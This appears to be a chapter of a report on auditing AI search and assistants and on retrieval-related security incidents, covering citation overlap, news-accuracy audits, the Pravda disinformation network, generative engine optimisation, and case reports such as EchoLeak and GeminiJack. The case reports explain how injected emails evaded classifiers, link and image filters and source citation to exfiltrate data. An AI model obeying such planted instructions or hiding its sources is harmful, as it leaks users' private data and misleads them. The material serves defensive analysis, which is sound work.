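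Short answers are easy to grade, but tests that use them miss much of what can go wrong in longer work. A report can reach the right conclusion while leaving out a serious objection or relying entirely on one source. An agent that takes actions can do harm on the way to a correct result, for instance by emailing a stranger to ask for the answer, and a grader who sees only the final answer would count that as a success.

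## Audits of deployed assistants and AI search engines

Researchers controlled the document store, the retriever or the context in the experiments described so far, but auditors of live products such as ChatGPT or Google's AI search control only the question. They send a fixed set of questions to several products and code each answer, for example by whether it repeats a false claim and which websites it cites.

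Auditors see the pages a product cites, but not everything it retrieved, so they can seldom tell which stage caused a failure. The product may also cite pages that had no effect on the answer and omit pages that did. Companies change their products without notice, so the results describe a product only as it was at the time of the audit.

### Cited sources and ordinary search results

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., September 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above the ordinary results, typically cited 9 pages. GPT-4o with an optional search tool typically cited none, because it could answer without searching. In a separate test, it named the capitals of all 249 countries and territories without searching. But when asked how the boxer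 Ricky Hatton had died, soon after his death was in the news, it replied that he was alive.

On average, 53% of the websites cited in an AI Overview were not among Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were not among the top 100. One possible reason is that an AI system may rewrite the user's query before searching, as *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes, and so get a different ranking.

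Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran a larger comparison on 7 and 8 December 2025. They sent 11,500 queries to Google and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed the 7,439 for which the ordinary results, the AI Overview and Gemini all gave sources. They measured the overlap between two lists of pages, $A$ and $B$, by the Jaccard similarity, the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either:

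$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

| Lists compared | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| AI Overview and ordinary Google results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary Google results | 0.16 |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary Google results, two runs | 0.78 |
| AI Overview, two runs | 0.66 |
| Gemini, two runs | 0.46 |

An overlap of 0.18 means that two lists of about nine pages share between two and three pages. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time, and the results, in the last three rows, show that random variation accounts for only part of the difference between systems.

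Ordinary search engines also return different pages from one another, so low overlap doesn't mean that AI search picks worse pages. On an overlap measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's and Bing's results scored 0.14, compared with 0.23 for Google's results and its AI Overviews.

AI search relied less than ordinary search on the most popular websites. The 1,000 most visited sites supplied the first-listed source for 52.7% of queries in ordinary Google results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. When all listed sources were counted, the gap between ordinary results and AI Overviews was only 1.3 percentage points. AI Overviews also cited Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than ordinary results did. Kirsten and colleagues found that most AI systems cited less popular sites than ordinary search did. GPT-4o with optional search was a partial exception,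 because the sites it did cite were often very popular.

Publishers' choices explain some of the missing sites. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*, all of which use a crawler setting to block Gemini from using their pages. According to Google's documentation, this setting doesn't affect AI Overviews, but sites that use it were also cited less often there. Grossman and colleagues controlled for popularity and type of site, but some other difference between the sites could still explain this gap.

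For questions about members of the U.S. Congress and their election opponents, 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search results had a medium or low credibility rating, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. Grossman and colleagues describe AI search as relying on less credible sources. This fits Gemini, but AI Overviews differed from ordinary results by less than a percentage point, and only about half of the sources had a rating.

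### Repeated questions

An AI product can give different answers to the same question. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, and repeated them five minutes later. With randomness set as low as each system allowed, between 9% and 27% of the answers changed from one kind to another. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, the AI Overview first answered no, which is correct, and then yes. A language model sorted the answers into the three kinds, so some of the changes may be labelling errors.

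Sources change even more over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the old and new lists of pages had a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 for AI Overviews and 0.45 for ordinary results. The range of topics covered in the answers stayed largely the same.

Small changes in a query's wording can also change the sources. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". Compared with two runs of an unchanged query, the edits lowered the similarity between source lists by 29% for AI Overviews, 14% for ordinary results and 4% for Gemini. When the sources changed more, the wording of the AI Overview also changed more (a correlation of 0.62). This is consistent with the retrieved pages affecting the answer, but the edit could instead have changed the sources and the text independently.

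### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A cited page may not exist, may not contain the claim or may contain only part of it. Auditors can measure the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, or the share of sentences that have a supporting citation. Suppose an answer has four sentences, three of them have one citation each, and two of those citations support their sentences. Then 67% of the citations support their sentences, but only 50% of the sentences have a supporting citation. An audit that reports only the first figure leaves out the sentence with no citation.

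Grossman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 25% of the citations in AI search answers did not support the sentences they were attached to. They didn't check citations this way in the products they tested themselves, so the figure doesn't describe those products.

A long list of sources can also hide how little evidence supports a claim. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues collected an AI Overview that declared Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed he had won. That post supports the answer on a strict count of citations, even though the answer is false.

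Even when a cited page supports a true sentence, the model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training, with the citation added because the page matches it. To find out, researchers would have to remove the page and ask the same question again, which auditors of a live product can't do.

### Answers about news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest audit of news answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to the press release, which beSpacific reposted as *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

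The 45% includes answers whose sourcing was seriously flawed but which had no major accuracy problems, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. According to the copy of the release at Library Learning Space, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. These add up to 51%, so at least 6% of the answers must have had both. The sourcing problems include missing and misleading attributions. The accompanying EBU and BBC toolkit also lists invented links, false statements about whether a source is available, and credit to the wrong outlet for a story that several outlets carried.

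Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If all four assistants gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall figure of 45% therefore depends heavily on one product, which may have changed since.

The EBU (2025) reported some improvement since the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, though error levels remained high. It also said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Its members have an interest in the outcome, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and are asking regulators to act. The journalists' judgments may still be right, but this is a reason to have the study repeated by people without such an interest.

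NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims, has run more frequent audits of 10 or 11 chatbots. It asks only about claims already known to be false. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it reported that chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to 0%. The figures for July 2025 come from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). In the table, the debunked shares for the two Augusts were calculated by subtracting the other two categories from the total. The last column divides false answers by all answers given.

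| Month | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Between the two Augusts, the share of given answers that were false rose by about a third rather than doubling. The share of all responses that correctly debunked a false claim also rose. Much of the change came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined. NewsGuard attributes this to live web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposes them to false pages.

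The jump from 20% to 35% within a single month suggests that the small number of claims is also a problem. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, but it tested only 10 claims. If all 110 combinations of chatbot and claim were independent, the standard error of a 28% rate would be about 4 percentage points. If all the chatbots responded alike to each claim, it would be about 14 points. The actual standard error is between these two values, so a few unusually persuasive claims can produce an apparent trend.

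The audits so far in this part lack a comparison with ordinary search. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) added that comparison in August 2026. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The test covered six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

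The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. AI summaries on search pages left a false story wholly unchallenged most often, followed by ordinary search results and then the chatbots. One test question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026. All the chatbots tested on this question pointed out the false premise. The comparison with search results doesn't show what users end up believing, since someone reading a list of links may compare several pages.

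### The Pravda network and data voids

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and influencers. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide*, an investigation with the Finnish company Check First, traced the network to an IT company in Crimea and found that it expanded to more countries and languages in 2024. Few people read the sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

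The tactic could work by getting the false articles into a model's training data or into the results a chatbot finds when it searches the web. A citation of a Pravda page is good evidence that the chatbot found it through search, but a false answer without such a citation could come from training data, search or something else.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), published in March, reports NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false stories that the network had spread, using three styles of question for each story, for a total of 450 answers. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of the answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. NewsGuard concluded that the network had infected the chatbots.

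In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a very different result from testing four chatbots on 22 April 2025. Only 5% of the chatbots' 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have covered so little that a search returns whatever else exists.

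Alyukov and colleagues used 13 questions of three kinds. Five came from the NewsGuard report, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. Three were about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five repeated details found only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Each question produced 32 answers, because the researchers ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern.

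| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| From the NewsGuard report | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

This pattern fits the data-void explanation. It also resembles Zhang and colleagues' laboratory finding that planted texts succeed less often when the store holds more passages with the correct answer.

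But the narrow questions, unlike the broad ones, ask about details that little else covers, and they also closely match the wording of the Pravda stories. Retrievers tend to favour literal matches, so the Pravda pages might have ranked high even if some other sources had covered the same details. Alyukov and colleagues didn't measure how much reliable material existed on each topic. An auditor could separate the effect of matching wording from the effect of scarce coverage by asking questions that copy a Pravda story's wording on a topic that major newspapers have covered in depth.

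The false answers and the Pravda citations also came mostly from different products. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, which was 13.5% of its own answers, but it never cited a Pravda site. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 answers that did. Only four of those 34 used a Pravda page to support a false claim. Most of the false answers therefore had no visible connection to the network. Gemini could have read Pravda pages without citing them, learned the claims in training or guessed.

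Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones meant to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it. The third criticism can't apply to every such answer, because NewsGuard counted debunks separately. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions, which made it easy for the chatbots to say no. The two audits also tested different products on different dates, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from the questions.

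NewsGuard's result is evidence that chatbots often repeat these stories when asked about them in certain ways. It doesn't show that the Pravda network caused this, because the network copies stories that also appear elsewhere. Sadeghi and Blachez write that 3.6 million of its articles are now part of the chatbots' output, but that figure is how many articles the network published in 2024, not how many any chatbot used. Alyukov and colleagues' result is evidence that such answers are rare when the question is neutral, and that Pravda citations are concentrated on obscure topics. Their study used only 13 questions, so it can't rule out that deliberate seeding works on some topics.

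A false answer can also result from both a data void and deliberate seeding, and Lawfare describes both as causes. Someone who wants a false page to reach a chatbot would do best to publish it on a topic with no competing pages. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that the network might target data voids in this way but consider it unlikely, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the topic. The network could still benefit from data voids without targeting them. Neither audit used a sample of real users' questions, so neither shows how often people receive such answers.

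### Generative engine optimisation

Companies have lawful reasons to want AI systems to use their pages. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice of writing pages for this purpose generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. Their test collection, GEO-Bench, scores a page's visibility in an answer. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes the measures, which include the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite the page and another that gives more weight to sentences near the beginning. If 40 words of a 100-word answer are in sentences that cite a company's page, the page scores 40% on the first measure.

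Tests of this kind, like some of the attacks on product recommendations, usually use a frozen context, in which the rewritten page is placed among a fixed set of competitors. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with a simulated search stage in which losses earlier in the pipeline could cancel out gains in the final answer.

Kong and colleagues published pages on a live website for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six products with the same specifications and nearly the same price. One had its original description and reviews, and five had versions rewritten by different GEO methods. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then opened the pages and ranked the six products.

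The version rewritten with a method called CORE came first most often, for 76.3% of the brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. So rewriting can strongly affect how a live product ranks the pages it reads. But the prompt supplied the pages' addresses, so the experiment didn't test whether the products would have found them, although the paper describes the pages as retrieved from the live web.

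CORE also had an advantage over the other methods because Kong and colleagues used ChatGPT's rankings of the same products to improve the CORE texts that hadn't won before the final test. CORE's gains on Gemini and Grok suggest that this tuning wasn't the only reason it succeeded. But when Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same texts directly, it ranked CORE's version last on average and most often ranked the original first.

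The order of the addresses also mattered. On ChatGPT, CORE's version won 73.8% of the time with one fixed order and 93.8% with the reverse. Reporting only the second figure would be accurate but would hide the effect of order.

Another method adds statistics to a page. An automatic check flagged all 80 product descriptions produced by this method for numbers that contradicted the specifications or had no basis in them. It flagged 6 of the 320 descriptions produced by the other four methods. A company that added statistics this way without checking them could publish false claims about its own products.

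Companies that sell GEO services often report a client's "visibility", which can mean several things. *From Prompt to Recommendation* points out that a system can retrieve a page and leave out the brand, cite a page without making much use of it, or mention a brand without citing its site. More citations, for example, needn't bring more mentions or more customers. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, 2025) reports that AI search strongly favours third-party coverage over brands' own pages, and recommends that companies seek such coverage. If AI search does favour it, a company would have less to gain by rewriting its own site.

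Grossman and colleagues doubt that generative engine optimization (GEO) is reliable, because AI Overviews and Gemini share few sources and each changes its sources between runs. This variation makes an average gain hard to detect, though it doesn't rule one out. Suppose an assistant cites a page in 30% of runs before the page is rewritten and 40% after. A tester would need about 350 runs before and 350 after to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A vendor's comparison of one answer from before the rewrite with one from after is therefore almost no evidence that the rewrite worked.

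Even 700 runs wouldn't separate the effect of the rewrite from a change in the product. If Google changes its AI Overviews between the two sets of runs, a client's citations may rise even if the rewrite had no effect. An independent tester could choose half of a client's pages at random, rewrite only those, and compare the two halves over the same weeks. The tester should also choose the questions in advance, preferably from records of what people ask, because otherwise a vendor can pick questions that repeat the page's new wording.

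## Case reports: incidents and demonstrations in products

Auditors of a live product seldom know which passages it read, but security researchers who attack one do, because they planted the passage themselves. In a case report, they can therefore trace one text from the document store to the result.

There are three kinds of report. In a demonstration, researchers make a system fail in their own test. A patched flaw is a weakness the vendor confirmed and fixed before anyone was known to have exploited it. In a case of harm, a real person or organisation lost something, such as money or privacy.

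News coverage often blurs the difference between incidents and demonstrations. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, labels one article about the GeminiJack flaw a hazard because it reported no actual harm. It labels another an incident on the grounds that the flaw caused direct harm by leaking company data.

### EchoLeak and GeminiJack

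EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, discovered it. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study. GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and the related Vertex AI Search. The security company Noma found it in June 2025 and told Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Both flaws have been patched.

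**Who could write to the store.** Anyone could plant the EchoLeak text by emailing an employee, because Copilot searches the mailbox. A GeminiJack attacker could send an email or a calendar invitation, or share a document. The poisoning experiments assume that an attacker can get a text into the store, which is easy here because most companies accept email from strangers.

**Why the text was retrieved.** An attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the discoverers' solution, which was to send one long email in many parts. Each part had a heading on a different staff matter, followed by the same instruction. If a system splits the email into passages, each passage can match different questions. If each part were retrieved for 2% of an employee's questions, with no overlap,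 twenty parts would cover 40%.

Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't say how often. He also didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether it used one at all, so he couldn't use a subtler method in which random changes to a text's characters shift its embedding but leave it readable to a language model. With one OpenAI embedding model, the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7.

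Gemini Enterprise retrieved the GeminiJack text when an employee made a relevant search, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Both attacks fit Chang and colleagues' finding that an instruction needs related text around it to be retrieved.

**What the model could reach.** The EchoLeak instruction could use anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and the files and messages fetched for the question. The GeminiJack instruction made Gemini run another search for terms the attacker had chosen, so the attack could reach any data the employee was allowed to read in the company's connected sources, whatever the employee had asked about.

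Neither attack required the assistant to open a file that the employee couldn't open. The assistant used the employee's access rights while following an outsider's instructions. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares the model to a program that runs with more privileges than the person who started it.

In both tests, the instruction made the model include an image in its reply. The image's web address led to the attacker's server and contained the stolen text. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the reply, so the request delivered the data without a click. Reports call such attacks "zero-click", although the employee still has to ask the assistant something.

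The EchoLeak researchers got past four safeguards:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites, but it missed links written in a less common format.
- The browser loaded images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch content from other sites on request.
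- Copilot normally names its sources, but the email told it not to mention that email.

The second and third safeguards were fixed software rules, which security advice usually prefers to a model's judgement. Such rules reliably stop the cases they cover, but each of these had a gap.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. Microsoft's vulnerability record, published on 11 June and reproduced by the database GCVE (2025), describes the flaw in one sentence and doesn't explain the fix. A general account of the company's defences by Microsoft (2025) describes its response to a similar report by another researcher, Johann Rehberger. Microsoft first used fixed rules to block the route through images, then blocked others, including certain untrusted links. The account doesn't mention EchoLeak, so Microsoft may have fixed that flaw differently.

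Google finished its fix by November 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise, so the two no longer share language-model processes. Noma's blog post claims that the fix addresses the confusion between instructions and content. But Noma's research lead told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know what had changed, so outsiders can't check the claim.

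The EchoLeak discoverers also give conflicting answers on whether companies using Copilot could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as he knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, notes that companies could set Copilot to ignore outside emails. That setting would keep the planted text out of the context, but Copilot could no longer answer questions about emails from customers.

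### Morris II and text that copies itself

Morris II, named after the worm that copied itself across the internet in 1988, demonstrates how an instruction can spread from one store to another. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, the instruction arrived in an email, and an AI email assistant saved it in its RAG database. The assistant then wrote new emails containing sensitive information and the same instruction. If a recipient's assistant also saves incoming mail, the cycle can repeat there.

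Whether such a text would spread widely depends on how many new stores each affected store infects on average. Suppose an assistant writes to $m$ people. Let $r$ be the chance that it retrieves the planted email when writing to one of them, $c$ the chance that the model then copies the instruction, and $a$ the share of recipients with a similar assistant. The average number of new infections is

$$R=m\,r\,c\,a$$

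With invented values of $m=40$, $r=0.2$, $c=0.5$ and $a=0.3$, $R$ is 1.2, so the number of new infections grows by 20% per round at first. If a better retriever halves $r$, $R$ falls to 0.6 and the text soon stops spreading. The demonstration shows that the cycle can work, but estimating $R$ would require data on real mailboxes.

A person who reads each email before sending it could also break the cycle, but only if they notice the copied instruction. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot in Outlook, which drafts text that the user has to approve and send.

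A patched flaw in Gemini shows that a shared store can also let data out. The security company Miggo found that instructions in a calendar invitation could make Gemini create a new event containing summaries of private meetings (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In some companies' configurations, the attacker could see that event. The attack needed no image or outside web address, so rules like Copilot's restrictions on links and images would not have stopped it. It also got past defences meant to detect malicious prompts, because the instructions looked plausible on their own.

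### Private documents in the wrong person's context

A RAG system can also expose private information without an attacker. Suppose a company keeps all its documents in one index, and an employee asks about next year's staffing. The closest match may be a confidential list of planned redundancies. If the retriever ranks passages only by similarity, without checking what the employee is allowed to read, it will put the list in the model's context and the model will summarise it, even though both are working as designed.

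A shared cache, which stores earlier results so that the system doesn't have to produce them again, can cause the same failure. If the head of personnel asks about staffing, and the cache looks up answers by the wording of the question alone, the next employee who asks the same question will receive the answer written for the head of personnel.

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI reported that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The bug caused harm, but it involved account data rather than passages fetched by a retriever.

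The remedy is to remove every passage the user has no right to read before ranking the rest. Filtering after ranking keeps private text out of the context too, but it can leave the model with nothing to read. If a user may read a share $s$ of the documents, and access is unrelated to rank, the chance that none of the top $k$ passages survives the filter is

$$(1-s)^k$$

With $s=0.1$ and $k=5$, that is 59%. A system that filters first returns the five best passages that the user may read. Filtering only the finished answer is riskier, because the model has already read the private text and may paraphrase it in a way the filter misses.

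If passages are filtered by access rights first, a search of an HNSW index may miss some that the user is allowed to read. The index finds passages by moving between neighbouring vectors, so when the user has access to only a few, the search has to pass through many forbidden ones. The access rights stored in the index also have to be current, or someone who has left a project can still retrieve its files. The system must also check access rights before it returns a cached answer.

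Microsoft recommends fine-grained permissions and sensitivity labels to control which data Copilot uses, and customers can stop Copilot from summarising certain labelled files. Another option is to keep the index on the user's device. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a way to keep queries and private documents local, but the device's limited memory restricts the size of the index and the model.

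Access filtering wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read the planted email. It does limit the damage, since an injected instruction can reach only what that employee may read. An employee with access to the whole company's files is therefore a more valuable target than one with access to a single project.

### Injected instructions outside the laboratory

Retrieved instructions can change a model's behaviour even when nobody intended an attack. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes a demonstration RAG system that a developer built over a software tool's documentation. When asked about the meaning of life, the system answered as "a witty gerbil", probably because the model followed a sample prompt in the documentation that gave it that role.

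Injected instructions on the public web are hard to count because a program that searches pages for text addressed to AI systems would also find tutorials, jokes and researchers' tests. Even a correct count of malicious pages would not measure harm, since a page has no effect unless an assistant retrieves it. A single popular documentation page containing injected instructions could affect thousands of users. To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know how often assistants retrieve each page and how often they follow its instructions.

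People outside research appear to be trying such attacks. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) states that hostile groups are already testing them to steal information and gain access to systems. Microsoft has also described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that can influence an assistant's later advice. In its hypothetical example, a company commits millions to a fictional cloud supplier after a finance chief clicks such a button. Microsoft adds that it can no longer reproduce several of the behaviours reported earlier.

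Help Net Security describes two further cases involving programming assistants. In a demonstration, an assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent pieces of code and an access key to an outside address. The default settings of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, allowed connections to that address.

The other case went beyond a researcher's test: in July 2025, an update to Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor contained an instruction to delete users' files and cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later. Help Net Security doesn't report that anyone lost data, so its account supports labeling this a patched flaw but not a case of harm. The instruction came in the update itself, so no retriever had to select it.

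### Which cases become public

Security companies have reasons to publish striking cases. Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind and offered its own protective software on the same page. Willison (2025), in a post about Ravia's account, described EchoLeak as an extension of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be true, since EchoLeak needed no click. A researcher whose planted email is never retrieved has little to publish, so we can't tell from published cases what share of attempts succeed.

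Vendors' disclosure policies also affect the count. Microsoft can fix Copilot on its own servers without customers installing anything, so it could make such fixes without announcing them. Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824*, from June 2026, records another patched flaw that could disclose information from Copilot, and gives transparency as the reason for publishing the record. A vendor that publishes such records will appear to have more flaws than one that doesn't.

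Severity scores describe how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, so they don't measure how often attacks happen either. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw's exploitation status as "none".

Microsoft also confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, according to both of the discoverers' pages, but neither page explains how Microsoft checked. Such checks are difficult because a stolen message can leave in what looks like an ordinary image request. If investigators examine $n$ randomly chosen mailboxes, would detect an attack with probability $d$, and find none, the highest attack rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about

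$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

That is 0.3% for 1,000 mailboxes with perfect detection. If only half of all attacks appear in the logs, the figure is 0.6%, or up to 600 affected mailboxes in a company with 100,000.
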